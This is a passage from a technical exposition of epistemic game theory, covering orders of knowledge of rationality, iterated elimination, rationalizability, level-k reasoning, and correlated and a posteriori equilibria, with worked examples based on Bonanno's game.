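| w2 | A | e | yes | yes |
| w3 | A | g | yes | yes |
| w4 | D | g | yes | yes |
| w5 | D | h | yes | no |

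Both players are rational at w3 and at the only states one link away, w2 and w4. The theorem therefore applies with n = 1, and A and g survive two rounds. It does not apply with n = 2, because a second link can lead to w1 or w5.

The chain from w3 through w4 to w5 follows the eliminations in reverse order. Bob plays g because he expects Ann to play D, and Ann plays D at w4 because Bob might play h, but nothing justifies h. Elimination therefore removes h, then D in the next round, and g in the round after that.

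We can extend this chain by one link, since C is optimal only if Bob might play g.

| Strategy | Optimal only if the opponent might play | Links to h | Rounds survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | (never optimal) | 0 | 0 |
| D | h | 1 | 1 |
| g | D | 2 | 2 |
| C | g | 3 | 3 |

The other four strategies justify one another in a circle, because A is a best reply to e, e to B, B to f, and f to A. Following these justifications never leads to an irrational choice, so all four survive every round.

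The other chain from w3 shows that the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. It leads through w2 to w1, where Ann is certain that Bob plays e but irrationally plays B, which gives her 5, when A would give her 6. B would have been right if she had expected f, so A may still survive the third round. The irrational choice two links away means only that the players' beliefs in this model don't guarantee that it does.

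### Why the bound cannot be improved

Tan and Werlang's Lemma 5.2 shows that knowledge of rationality of order n rules out no more strategies than n + 1 rounds of elimination do. Every strategy that survives those rounds is optimal under some belief hierarchy that includes knowledge of rationality of order n. They give the proof in working papers, but for finite games we can construct the types directly.

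The construction uses the standard fact that a strategy is a best reply to some belief if no strategy or mixture strictly dominates it. (With three or more players, the belief may have to treat the opponents' choices as correlated.) Each strategy s that survives m rounds gets a type (s, m). If m is at least 1, s is a best reply to some belief in which opponents play only strategies that survive m − 1 rounds. The type (s, m) holds this belief and is certain that an opponent who plays r has the type (r, m − 1). Types with m = 0 can believe anything.

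A player of type (s, m) who plays s is rational whenever m is at least 1. No strategy removed in earlier rounds could do better, because a best reply to the type's belief among all strategies would have survived those rounds. Each link lowers the number in the label by one, so any chain of n links from (s, n + 1) ends at a type with the number 1, and every player along it is rational. In Bonanno's game, for example, the type (C, 3) is certain of (g, 2), which is certain of (D, 1), which is certain of (h, 0).

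A model with too few types may rule out some of the surviving strategies. Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Kneeland (2020), in *Two Approaches to Iterated Reasoning in Games*, call a type structure *complete* if, like the universal type space, it has a type for every possible belief about the opponents' strategies and types. In a complete structure, the strategies consistent with rationality and belief in rationality up to order n are exactly those that survive n + 1 rounds of elimination.

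A smaller type structure can exclude more choices. Suppose two players each pick a whole number from 1 to 10. A player earns 1 by picking exactly one less than the opponent, or if both pick 1, and nothing otherwise. The first round removes 10 because it never earns anything. An even mixture of the other numbers dominates it, though no single number does. The number 9 survives the first round because it is a best reply to 10. But if no type in the model gives 10 any probability, no rational player picks 9. The assumption that excludes 9 is then about what players happen to expect, not about whether they are rational.

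### When players think differently of one another

So far, all players have had the same order of knowledge of rationality. But Ann may believe that Bob is rational without believing that Carol is. Shi and Naumov (2024) represent such cases with graphs in *Uncommon Belief in Rationality*. Each node stands for a rational player, and an arrow from Ann's node to Bob's means that Ann believes that Bob is rational. A path from Ann through Bob to Carol means that Ann believes that Bob believes that Carol is rational. These paths correspond to strings of belief operators, whereas the chains in earlier sections pass through states that players cannot rule out.

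In each round, players remove the strategies that are dominated when the players their arrows point to use only strategies that survived the previous round. They assume that any player their arrows don't point to could choose any strategy. Shi and Naumov remove only strategies dominated by another pure strategy, which simplifies the calculation.

Their example is a guessing game in which Ann, Bob and a child each pick a whole number from 1 to 10, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average of the other two numbers wins. If all three are rational and commonly believe this, the highest number that survives elimination falls from 10 to 7, 5, 3, 2 and finally 1.

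Now suppose that Ann and Bob commonly believe each other to be rational but think that the child might pick anything. After the first round, the highest target Ann considers possible is two thirds of the average of 7 and 10, or about 5.7, so she rules out numbers above 6. The next round lowers this limit to 5. The highest target is then two thirds of the average of 5 and 10, or exactly 5, so elimination stops.

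Whether the child really is irrational matters for the child but not for Ann and Bob. The table shows the highest number left for each player after each round.

| Player | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bob, who do not trust the child | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A rational child who knows what they think | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| A rational child who thinks that they trust everyone | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

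The last child's graph needs separate nodes for the Ann and Bob that the child imagines, because they differ from the real ones. All three players can follow the reasoning as far as it goes. The adults could take any number of steps, but they stop at 5 because they have no reason to eliminate anything more.

Shi and Naumov prove that in finite games this process always stops. They also prove that two nodes allow the same choices in every game exactly when the paths from each node have the same sequences of player labels. So even if two players' beliefs in rationality differ only at the hundredth order, they have different choices available in some game. An algorithm based on this result reduces any graph to its smallest equivalent form.

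The graphs leave out some kinds of uncertainty that type structures allow. Ann either believes that Bob is rational or considers all his strategies possible, so she cannot think that he is probably rational. She also cannot be unsure which of two sets of beliefs he has, because each node can have only one arrow to a given player.

### Levels of reasoning

Experimental economists often use a different model of limited reasoning, the *level-k model*. A level-0 player follows a fixed rule, called the *anchor*, such as choosing at random. A level-1 player gives a best reply to the anchor, a level-2 player gives a best reply to level 1, and so on.

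Suppose the anchor in Bonanno's game makes every strategy equally likely. Ann's expected payoffs are then 4.25 from A, 4 from B, 4.5 from C and 3.25 from D, so she plays C at level 1. Bob plays f at level 1, which gives him an expected payoff of 3. At level 2, Ann plays B, her best reply to f. She still plays B at level 3, and at level 4 she switches to A because Bob plays e at level 3.

A level-k strategy always survives k rounds of elimination, but it may survive many more. Ann's level-1 choice, C, survives three rounds, so it is consistent with knowledge of rationality up to order 2. In the number game, if the anchor makes players certain that the opponent picks 5, a level-1 player picks 4, which survives six rounds.

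A player's level therefore does not show how far their belief in rationality extends. Brandenburger and colleagues point out that choosing a level-k strategy establishes a limit of k steps on the player's reasoning about rationality only if the strategy survives k rounds of elimination but not k + 1. This condition fails in two of the games that researchers most often use to measure levels. In one version of the 11–20 game, for example, players choose a number from 11 to 20, and no round eliminates any strategy.

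Brandenburger and colleagues also build the anchor into the players' beliefs. They define a *1-type* as a type whose belief about the opponent's strategy matches the anchor, a *2-type* as a type that is certain of facing a 1-type, and so on. In a complete structure of this kind, every belief that meets these conditions belongs to some type.

Two theorems apply to such structures. If we look only at k-types, the strategies consistent with rationality and belief in rationality up to order k − 1 are exactly the level-k strategies. But if we look at all the types together, the strategies consistent with rationality and belief in rationality up to order n are again those that survive n + 1 rounds of elimination, whatever the anchor.

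The anchor constrains every type, but for a k-type it applies only after k − 1 links. This explains the second result, which seems surprising. A 2-type of Ann's must be certain that Bob's belief about her matches the anchor, but she can expect him to play anything. If she is certain that he plays h, her best reply is D. No level-k player would choose D with this anchor, yet it is consistent with rationality in this structure. For any given order of belief in rationality, the anchor is too many links away from some types to matter.

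### Deriving levels from beliefs

The *cognitive hierarchy model* is a variant of the level-k model in which a level-k player expects a mixture of all the lower levels. It starts with a distribution of levels in the population, and each player uses the part of it below their own level. Like the original, it can describe either people who cannot reason any further or people who think others reason less than they do.

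Liu (2024), in *Level-k Reasoning, Cognitive Hierarchy, and Rationalizability*, shows that the second interpretation is enough. Liu's players can reason without limit, and "level k" is only a label for a type. Three restrictions on beliefs give the labels their meaning:

- A level-k type considers only lower levels possible.
- It expects level 0 to choose each action with equal probability.
- It gives the lower levels their relative shares of the population.

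The players commonly believe that these restrictions hold and that everyone is rational. (Level-0 players count as rational because their payoffs do not depend on what anybody does.)

Liu proves that, except in special cases such as ties, these assumptions lead to the same choices as the cognitive hierarchy model. A level-k type's choices also stop changing after at most k steps. Every link from such a type leads to a lower level, so a chain reaches level 0 within k links, and nothing beyond that point affects anyone's choice. The choices may settle sooner. For example, if two players try to guess two thirds of their average, the lower number always wins, so every type above level 0 picks zero at the first step.

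Liu and Ziegler's *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* (2025) separates a player's level k from the order n of reasoning we assume. In their version of the level-k model, each type is certain that the opponent is exactly one level lower. If n is at least k, the model gives the usual level-k choices. If n is smaller than k, the reasoning does not reach the anchor, and the model allows every strategy that survives n rounds of elimination. For example, if we assume only that a level-4 player is rational, the player could choose any undominated strategy.

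The cognitive hierarchy model does not match elimination as closely, and Liu and Ziegler give a game in which none of the model's types makes choices consistent with belief in rationality. We can see how this might happen in Bonanno's game. Suppose that more than six sevenths of players are at level 0 and choose at random. Then Bob plays f and Ann plays C at every higher level. Ann keeps playing C, even though the fourth round of elimination removes it, because she always thinks she is probably facing someone who chooses at random.

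If we don't know the anchor, these models may predict very little. Liu and Ziegler show that if players may have any beliefs about which lower level they face, then every undominated strategy is possible at every level above 0 for some anchor. This is because an undominated strategy is a best reply to some belief, so we can use that belief as the anchor and assume the player is certain of facing level 0.

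This changes if players above level 1 expect only opponents above level 0. *Robust Downward Reasoning and Rationalizability* (Liu and Ziegler, 2026) shows that in some two-player games, such players can never choose a particular rationalizable strategy, whatever the anchor. Any such game must have at least four strategies per player and nine in total. In the paper's example, Ann has five strategies and Bob has four.

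In this game, two of Ann's strategies are best replies only if Bob might play L and might also play R. L is a best reply only if Ann might play the first of her two strategies, and R only if she might play the second. Elimination keeps all four strategies because they support one another. But reasoning by levels starts from an anchor, and no anchor makes both L and R best replies at level 1. The payoffs then prevent the missing one from becoming a best reply at a higher level, so Ann never has a reason to play either of her two strategies above level 1. The results differ because elimination starts with every strategy and removes some, whereas reasoning by levels starts with a few and adds others.

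### Limited depth and limited knowledge

A limit on what players know or believe is different from a limit on how many layers of belief they can think about. In the consecutive numbers example, mutual knowledge that both numbers are positive holds only up to some finite order, even though the players can think about every order.

Conversely, players who can think about only a few layers may still have common belief. *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty* (Kets 2012) models limited depth by letting a player of a given type assign a probability to a group of the other player's types, but not to the individual types within it. Suppose that Ann believes that a good is valuable and that Bob believes so too. She groups together a type of Bob who believes that she believes it and a type who believes that she doesn't. She therefore has no belief at all about whether Bob believes that she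 believes it.

Now suppose that Ann and Bob make eye contact. Whenever both believe this, each also believes that the other does, and so on at every order. These higher-order events are all the same event, so Ann needs only a few layers of reasoning to think about it. Kets proves that players with limited depth can have beliefs about a higher-order event exactly when it coincides with one of sufficiently low order.

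For such players, two definitions of common knowledge that are equivalent in partitional models are no longer equivalent. In another of Kets's examples, a public event gives the players common belief in a fact, but they do not have mutual belief of order 3 in it, because neither can assign a probability to the event they would have to believe.

The theorem about rounds is compatible with beliefs of limited depth, since n + 1 rounds of elimination require only a limited number of layers of belief. Brandenburger and colleagues note that whether a player is rational and believes in rationality up to order n depends only on the player's beliefs up to order n + 1.

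The two limits can produce the same behaviour, and Liu concludes that choices alone cannot show whether players who follow the cognitive hierarchy model have infinitely many layers of belief. However, Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023), in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, found a way to get some evidence about this from choices in pairs of games. They call a player *strategic* if they have some method for choosing, whether or not it is rational. For example, someone who always picks an action that could pay 6, because 6 is their lucky number, is strategic.

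In one illustration, Ann and Bob play two games. Bob's payoffs are the same in both, and Ann's differ only in that her actions are relabelled. She has a dominant action in each game. If Bob is certain that she is rational, he expects her to play these dominant actions, and he chooses his second action in the first game and his first action in the second. If he gives probability 1/5 to her following the lucky-number rule, he chooses his fourth action in the first game and his first action in the second. If he thinks that she has no method, he can't use her payoffs to predict what she will do, so he expects the same behaviour from her in both games and chooses the same action in both.

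Bob's choices can therefore show that he is thinking about Ann's method even though he isn't certain that she is rational. Friedenberg and Kneeland ran an experiment with longer chains of players, in which each player's payoff depended on the next player's choice. At least 60% of subjects reasoned further about others' methods than about others' rationality, and these subjects earned more on average than the rest. The 60% estimate is cautious because the researchers credited each subject with the most reasoning about rationality, and the least reasoning about methods, that fitted the subject's choices.

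This suggests that most subjects stopped relying on others' rationality before they reached the limit of their ability to think about others' thoughts. However, the test assumes that people who see no method in an opponent expect the same behaviour in both games. If some of them expected different behaviour for no particular reason, they could appear to be reasoning about a method. Friedenberg and Kneeland also tested a more specific account, in which people think that an opponent is either rational or follows a simple rule, such as aiming for the highest possible payoff or avoiding the lowest. The choices of 88% of subjects fitted this account.

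## Which strategies can be played under common knowledge of rationality?

Each further order of knowledge of rationality justifies one more round of elimination, so common knowledge of rationality justifies every round. In a finite game, elimination eventually stops, and under common knowledge of rationality the players choose only strategies that remain. Conversely, every combination of the remaining strategies can be played under common knowledge of rationality, including combinations in which a player has guessed wrong about another's choice.

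### Justifying a choice without end

Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently proposed rationalizability in 1984. In *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, Bernheim asks how a player could defend a choice. Ann's strategy must be a best reply to what she believes about Bob's. For each strategy she thinks he might choose, she must also be able to say what he could believe about hers that would make his a best reply, and so on without end.

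Bernheim assigns a set of strategies to each finite sequence of players. A strategy is in Ann's set for the sequence "Bob, Carol" if Ann thinks it possible that Bob thinks it possible that Carol will choose it. In a model with states, these are the strategies that Carol plays at the ends of chains with one link of Ann's followed by one of Bob's. The sets are consistent if each strategy in them is a best reply to some belief about strategies in the sets for sequences with one more player added at the end. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best reply to a belief about strategies in consistent sets.

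Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, defines rationalizability without the infinite sequence. In later terminology, a *best reply set* contains strategies for each player, each of which is a best reply to a belief about the other players' strategies in the set. A strategy is rationalizable if it belongs to some best reply set. This is equivalent to Bernheim's definition, because the strategies each belief refers to are themselves justified by beliefs about strategies in the set, and so on without end. Combining two best reply sets gives another, since each strategy is still a best reply to the same belief. So there is a largest best reply set, and it contains exactly the rationalizable strategies.

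Rationalizability was controversial because it allows more strategies than *Nash equilibrium*, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to what the others actually choose. In one of Bernheim's examples, Ann and Bob have four strategies each. In the only Nash equilibrium, both choose their second strategy and get 3. Their first and third strategies are also rationalizable, because each is a best reply to the other player's first or third strategy. If both players use only these two and are equally good at guessing, each gets 3.5 on average, so both would prefer this to the equilibrium. The fourth strategies are not rationalizable, because Ann's is a best reply only if Bob might choose his, and his is not a best reply to any belief about what Ann will do.

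### Why elimination gives the same answer

Bernheim and Pearce required players to treat their opponents' choices as independent of one another. Dropping this requirement gives *correlated rationalizability*. In finite games, the correlated rationalizable strategies are exactly those that survive repeated elimination of strictly dominated strategies.

This follows from Pearce's result that a strategy is a best reply to some belief exactly when no strategy or mixture strictly dominates it. We have already seen one direction, that a strictly dominated strategy is never a best reply.

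For the other direction, suppose that Ann's strategy s is not a best reply to any belief. We can define a new game in which Ann chooses a mixture and an adversary chooses strategies for all her opponents at once. Ann's score is the payoff from her mixture minus the payoff she would have got from s. Each of the adversary's mixtures corresponds to a belief that Ann could hold about her opponents. Since s is not a best reply to any of these beliefs, Ann can get a positive score against each of the adversary's mixtures. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, she must then have a single mixture that gets a positive score whatever the adversary does, which means that this mixture strictly dominates s.

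Every strategy in a best reply set survives elimination. As long as all the set's strategies remain in the game, each is a best reply to a belief about remaining strategies, so nothing dominates it. Therefore none of them can be the first eliminated.

Conversely, the survivors form a best reply set. By Pearce's result, each survivor does at least as well as every other survivor against some belief about survivors. As before, no removed strategy does better against that belief.

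### Beliefs that connect two opponents

With only two players, each has a single opponent, so the two versions of rationalizability coincide. *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* (Brandenburger and Dekel, 1987) gives an example with three players in which they differ. We can retell it as a story about bets.

Ann and Bob each choose heads or tails, and Carol makes one of three bets. She can bet that Ann chooses heads or that Ann chooses tails, and wins 1 if she is right. Or she can bet that Ann and Bob match, and wins 0.7 if they do. If she bets on a match, Ann and Bob each get 2 for matching and nothing otherwise. If she bets on Ann's choice, Ann and Bob each get 1 for choosing heads and nothing for choosing tails.

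Suppose Carol thinks that Ann and Bob will match, and that they are equally likely to match on heads or on tails. Betting on a match then gives her 0.7, while each of the other bets has an expected payoff of 0.5. But if she treats their choices as independent, betting on a match is never a best reply. Let p be the probability that Ann chooses heads. The probability of a match is then an average of p and 1 − p, weighted by Bob's probabilities, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. A bet on Ann's more likely choice wins with that larger probability and pays more when it wins.

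Requiring independence therefore leaves one strategy for each player. Carol never bets on a match, so Ann and Bob choose heads, and Carol bets that Ann will choose heads. Without the requirement, every strategy is rationalizable. For example, Ann can choose tails if she thinks Bob is equally likely to choose either side and is certain that Carol bets on a match.

This belief of Ann's treats Bob's and Carol's choices as independent, but Carol's belief, one link away, violates independence. So to rule out tails, we must assume both that Ann's own beliefs satisfy independence and that she knows Carol's do. Tan and Werlang therefore treat independence as a separate axiom and assume that it is common knowledge, just as rationality is. Players can then choose exactly the strategies that are rationalizable in the original sense, whereas with the rationality axiom alone they can choose exactly those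 that survive elimination.

Bernheim defends independence by arguing that the players' choices cannot affect each other, and that any communication between them should be part of the game. But Carol can treat Ann's and Bob's choices as correlated without thinking that they affect each other. For example, she may know that they grew up in the same town but not whether people there prefer heads or tails. Brandenburger and Dekel suggest that independence suits a laboratory where the players sit in separate rooms, and that correlation suits players who may have observed the same outside events. Rationality alone doesn't limit what Carol thinks about such things, so the correlated version seems the right one here. From now on, "rationalizable" refers to that version.

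### The theorem and its proof

**Theorem.** In a finite game, the strategies in a combination are all rationalizable exactly when some partitional model has a state at which the players choose that combination and their rationality is common knowledge.

Suppose first that rationality is common knowledge at ω, so that all players are rational at every reachable state. Let C be the collection of strategies they play at these states. Any strategy Ann plays at a reachable state is a best reply to her belief there. That belief gives positive probability only to states one link further on, which are also reachable, so it gives positive probability only to strategies in C. The same is true of the other players. Therefore C is a best reply set, and it includes the strategies chosen at ω.

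Conversely, every combination of rationalizable strategies can be played under common knowledge of rationality. The proof uses a model with one state for each combination, where the players choose the strategies in that combination. Two states are linked for a player when the player's own strategy is the same in both, so players know their own choices and nothing more about the state. Bonanno uses this construction with his probability-free test of rationality, and Halpern and Pass (2018) use it with probabilities in *A Logical Characterization of Iterated Admissibility*. Each rationalizable strategy is a best reply to some belief about the others' rationalizable strategies. In the model, a player who chooses that strategy holds that belief. Everyone is then rational at every state, so no chain leads to an irrational choice, and rationality is common knowledge throughout the model.

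A particular model may contain only some of the rationalizable strategies, but Dekel and Siniscalchi point out that an analyst who does not know what else the players commonly believe has to allow for all of them.

Some of these strategies look careless. Suppose Ann holds a free ticket that pays 1 if Bob turns right and nothing if he turns left. Throwing it away is never better than keeping it and is sometimes worse, so keeping it *weakly dominates* throwing it away. But if she is certain that Bob will turn left, she loses nothing by throwing it away. If Bob does not care which way he turns, her certainty is compatible with common knowledge of rationality. Pearce proposes a stronger form of rationalizability for players who are known to be cautious as well as rational.

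Caution is hard to combine with repeated elimination. A weakly dominated strategy is removed because the opponents might do anything, but the next round assumes that they will not use the strategies just removed. Halpern and Pass resolve this conflict by requiring each player to give positive probability to every combination of opposing strategies compatible with what that player assumes about the opponents' rationality.

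### What remains of Bonanno's game

In Bonanno's game, elimination leaves A and B for Ann and e and f for Bob. Ann's payoff comes first.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **e** | 6, 3 | 5, 4 |
| **f** | 4, 4 | 6, 3 |

The construction in the proof gives a model with four states.

| State | What Ann considers possible | What Bob considers possible | Who would gain by switching? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, e) | (A, e), (A, f) | (A, e), (B, e) | Bob, from 3 to 4 |
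| (A, f) | (A, e), (A, f) | (A, f), (B, f) | Ann, from 4 to 6 |
| (B, f) | (B, e), (B, f) | (A, f), (B, f) | Bob, from 3 to 4 |
| (B, e) | (B, e), (B, f) | (A, e), (B, e) | Ann, from 5 to 6 |

Suppose each player gives probability 3/4 to the opposing strategy that best justifies their own. Ann then mostly expects e when she plays A and f when she plays B, while Bob mostly expects B when he plays e and A when he plays f. All these choices are rational. At (A, e), for instance, Ann's expected payoff is 5.5 from A and would be 5.25 from B.

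The links of the chain (A, e), (A, f), (B, f), (B, e), (A, e) alternate between Ann and Bob, and the chain passes through all four states before returning to its start. Rationality is common knowledge at every state, but no state is a Nash equilibrium, because at each one player would gain by switching strategies.

Other models of this game lead to the same four strategies whenever rationality is common knowledge. Each strategy is rational only if the player thinks the opponent might play the strategy that justifies it, and these justifications form a circle, so chains lead to all four. Neither player's choice can therefore be common knowledge. For example, if Ann played A and knew that Bob knew it, she would expect him to play f, and then she would do better with B.

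### An equilibrium in which both expect to win

Brandenburger and Dekel show that common knowledge of rationality nevertheless leads to a kind of equilibrium, called a *subjective correlated equilibrium*. Before playing, each player privately observes something about a random event, and each has a plan for which strategy to play after each possible observation. Each player's plan is optimal given the others' plans, but the players may disagree about the probabilities of the event.

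Players judge their plans in advance, so they can plan anything for observations they are certain will not occur. In one example, the row player is certain of one outcome and plans to play a strictly dominated strategy after the other. The column player thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, so this plan affects which column they choose. An *a posteriori equilibrium* rules this out by requiring every choice to be optimal after the observation, even if the player gave that observation probability zero beforehand. In the example, the row player then never plays the dominated strategy, so the column player switches to the other column.

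Brandenburger and Dekel prove that the strategies players use in a posteriori equilibria are exactly the correlated rationalizable ones. In one direction, the strategies used in such an equilibrium form a best reply set. For the converse, suppose a mediator picks a combination of correlated rationalizable strategies and tells each player only their own part, and each player holds beliefs about the others' instructions that justify following their own. This model is equivalent to the one in the theorem. If the players also treat the others' observations as independent of one another, whatever they have observed themselves, the result is rationalizability in the original sense.

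Brandenburger and Dekel see their result as a justification for using equilibrium concepts in game theory, but it justifies only a weak one. The players have to agree on what each of them does at each state, but they can disagree about how likely the states are. In the four-state model, Ann always gives probability 3/4 to a state in which she has guessed right and Bob has guessed wrong, and Bob always gives probability 3/4 to a state in which the reverse is true. It is common knowledge that each expects to outguess the other. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, gives a more extreme example, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss but both expect to win 3.

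### Adding a common prior

Players who share a prior cannot both be this optimistic. Aumann proves that if such players are all rational at every state, the probabilities of the different combinations of strategies form a *correlated equilibrium*. This means that if a mediator drew a combination from this distribution and told each player only their own part, no player would expect to gain by disobeying while the others obeyed.

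To prove this, suppose Ann plays the same strategy in several of her cells. It is optimal in each of them, so it is also optimal on average across them. If she knows only that the mediator has told her to play that strategy, only this average matters for her choice.

We can apply this to Bonanno's game. Write p(A, e) for the prior probability that Ann plays A and Bob plays e. Playing A is optimal for Ann only if e is at least twice as likely as f, so p(A, e) ≥ 2p(A, f). Playing f is optimal for Bob only if A is at least as likely as B, so p(A, f) ≥ p(B, f). The conditions for B and e are 2p(B, f) ≥ p(B, e) and p(B, e) ≥ p(A, e). Together they follow the chain through the four states:

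p(A, e) ≥ 2p(A, f) ≥ 2p(B, f) ≥ p(B, e) ≥ p(A, e).

The first and last terms are the same, so all the terms are equal. The two combinations with e each have probability 1/3, and the two with f each have probability 1/6. With a common prior, Ann must therefore give e a probability of exactly 2/3, and Bob must give A a probability of exactly 1/2. But all four combinations remain possible, and in each one somebody would gain by switching.

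In this game the common prior determines everyone's beliefs, but it often leaves more freedom. Aumann's example is the game of chicken. If both players yield, they get 6 each. If only one yields, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither yields, both get nothing. Suppose a mediator chooses with equal probability among the three combinations in which at least one player yields, and tells each player only their own move. A player told to yield thinks the other is equally likely to yield or not, and so expects 4 from yielding and 3.5 from refusing. A player told not to yield can infer that the other will, and gets 7 by following the instruction instead of 6 by yielding. Each player gets 5 on average. No Nash equilibrium, or random choice among Nash equilibria, gives both players that much.

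In type models, a common prior and common belief in rationality guarantee a correlated equilibrium only under a further condition. Dekel and Siniscalchi give an example in which one of Ann's types thinks two of Bob's strategies are equally likely and is indifferent between two of her own. Under the prior, she always chooses the one that does worse against what Bob is playing. There is common belief in rationality, and everyone's beliefs come from the prior, but the result is not a correlated equilibrium. To exclude such cases, Dekel and Siniscalchi require that a player's choice reveal nothing about the others beyond what the player's type already reveals. Aumann's model does not need this condition because his players know their own strategies, and their beliefs take that knowledge into account.

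Tan and Werlang consider a common prior the most demanding assumption they study. They find it more plausible when players have talked beforehand and agreed on a randomizing device than when they have had no chance to coordinate.

### What Nash equilibrium needs

With two players, Nash equilibrium requires knowledge of beliefs. Suppose Ann knows that Bob is rational and knows the probabilities he assigns to her strategies. Then every strategy she thinks he might play is a best reply to those probabilities. If Bob knows the same about Ann, every strategy he thinks she might play is a best reply to the probabilities she assigns to his strategies. The two sets of probabilities therefore form a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies.

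This argument uses only mutual knowledge of order 1, so common knowledge of rationality is not necessary for Nash equilibrium, just as it is not sufficient. The equilibrium describes the players' beliefs, not their actions. In Bonanno's game it consists of Ann's belief that e has probability 2/3 and Bob's belief that A has probability 1/2. Neither player needs to randomize, and any of the four combinations may result.

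The argument fails with three players, because two of them may disagree about the third. In an example from Tan and Werlang, all three players know one another's beliefs and have common knowledge of rationality. But the second player thinks the first will choose u with probability 1/3, while the third thinks the probability is 2/3, so no single mixed strategy for the first player matches both beliefs. To get a Nash equilibrium, we must also assume that any two players agree about a third and that each player treats their opponents' choices as independent.

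If elimination leaves one strategy for each player, those strategies are best replies to one another, and common knowledge of rationality is enough for Nash equilibrium. Otherwise, the players need some other basis for their expectations. Bernheim doubts that repeating the game helps, because players who know about the repetition are playing a new and larger game. One equilibrium may seem the obvious choice, but that depends on who is playing. He cites Thomas Schelling's example of two people who must meet in New York without having arranged a place. Two locals tend to go to Grand Central Station, and two tourists to the Empire State Building. If a local has to meet a tourist and each knows the other's habit, neither place is obvious, and they can't work out where to go just by being rational.

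## Do non-partitional information structures allow more strategies?

Watson overlooks what a silent dog implies, and two passengers can trust a faulty display. With rationality defined as before, errors like these don't allow any new strategies, because common belief in rationality allows exactly the same strategies as common knowledge of rationality. Errors do matter under a stricter definition of rationality, and they can also change how often the players choose each combination of strategies.

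### Common belief in place of common knowledge

Common belief is weaker than common knowledge, because the actual state may not be reachable. The strategies that players choose at the reachable states still form a best reply set, so we only have to add to the earlier proof that this set contains the strategies they choose at the actual state. Each player considers at least one state possible and is certain of their own choice. Ann's links from the actual state therefore lead to at least one state, and she makes the same choice there as at the actual state. That state is reachable, so her actual strategy is in the set.

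Common belief in rationality thus allows only rationalizable strategies. Common knowledge of rationality allows every combination of them, because the model used to prove this, which has one state for each combination, is partitional. As Bonanno points out, replacing belief with knowledge therefore doesn't change which strategies are possible.

This argument uses neither kind of introspection. Ann may be unsure what she believes, as long as she is certain what she is doing.

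Aumann wrote that the players must have common knowledge of the model itself, because otherwise the analysis would be incoherent. Fukuda (2024), in *Are the Players in an Interactive Belief Model Meta-certain of the Model*, examines how much of this common knowledge the elimination result needs. He allows beliefs that do not come from possibility sets. For example, someone unsure of the temperature may assign probability zero to each exact value, so that no value counts as possible. Fukuda proves that common belief in rationality still leads to strategies that survive elimination if each player reasons logically and is certain of their own strategy and beliefs, even if they are not certain of anyone else's beliefs.

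Requiring that as well would be very demanding. Suppose that people know only truths, and that at every state Ann and Bob each know which events the other knows and which the other does not. If Ann knows E, then Bob knows that she knows it, so he knows E too. The same holds with Ann and Bob swapped, and Fukuda concludes that they must all know exactly the same events. The usual assumption, that each knows how the other gets information, is much weaker.

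### A stricter test of rationality

Under a stricter test from Bonanno, a choice is irrational if some alternative is at least as good at every state the player considers possible and better at one or more of them. We can call players who pass this test *strongly rational*. The test uses only the players' rankings of outcomes, not probabilities.

Ann's free ticket pays 1 if Bob turns right and nothing if he turns left. If she knows that he turns left, throwing it away is strongly rational, because keeping it would gain her nothing at any state she considers possible. But if he turns right and she knows only truths, she must consider it possible that he does, so throwing the ticket away is not strongly rational. Common knowledge of strong rationality therefore excludes the combination "throw away, right" but not "throw away, left", and it excludes neither "throw away" nor "right" on its own.

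To find what remains in general, we have to delete combinations, which game theorists call *profiles*. Let X be the set of profiles that remain, and write x_i for player i's strategy in a profile x and x_−i for everyone else's. The profile x is *inferior* if some player i has an alternative s such that

π_i(s, x_−i) > π_i(x_i, x_−i), and

π_i(s, y_−i) ≥ π_i(x_i, y_−i) for every profile in X of the form (x_i, y_−i).

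In words, switching to s would help player i in this profile and would not hurt i in any remaining profile where i plays the same strategy. The *iterated deletion of inferior profiles* removes all such profiles at once and repeats until no inferior profiles are left. Bonanno credits the procedure to Robert Stalnaker, with a later correction by Bonanno and Nehring.

**Theorem.** In a finite game, players can choose a profile under common knowledge of strong rationality exactly when it survives the iterated deletion of inferior profiles.

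Bonanno illustrates the procedure with the following game. Ann picks the column and Bob the row, and Ann's payoff comes first.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **d** | 2, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 4 |
| **e** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 3 |
| **f** | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |

No strategy is strictly dominated, so ordinary elimination keeps all nine profiles. The new procedure keeps three.

| Round | Profiles removed | Who should switch |
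|---|---|---|
| 1 | (B, e) | Bob, to f |
| 1 | (C, e) | Bob, to d |
| 1 | (C, f) | Ann, to B |
| 2 | (B, d), (B, f), (C, d) | Ann, to A |

At (B, e), for instance, Bob gets 0 and would get 1 from f, which does just as well as e against Ann's other strategies. In the first round A does not rule out B or C, because A is worse than both against e. But once (B, e) and (C, e) have gone, Ann plays B or C only in profiles where A would give her more. (Bonanno removes (C, e) a round later, although it already meets his definition in the first round. The result is the same.)

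This leaves (A, d), (A, e) and (A, f). At (A, e) Ann gets 0, and B would have given her 1. The profile is still not inferior, because B would be worse for her against d and f. She can play A under common knowledge of strong rationality if she has no idea what Bob will do. Bob knows that she plays A, and against A he gets 1 whatever he chooses.

Repeatedly removing weakly dominated strategies would give a different answer. Both d and f weakly dominate e, so e would be removed in the first round, and only (A, d) and (A, f) would remain at the end. *The Role of Monotonicity in the Epistemic Analysis of Strategic Games* (2010) explains why we cannot replace strict dominance with weak dominance in the theorem about rationality and elimination. Adding opposing strategies can never make a strategy strictly dominated, but it can make one weakly dominated. For example, throwing away the ticket is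 not weakly dominated if Bob can only turn left, but it becomes so once he can also turn right.

### Why the actual state must be possible

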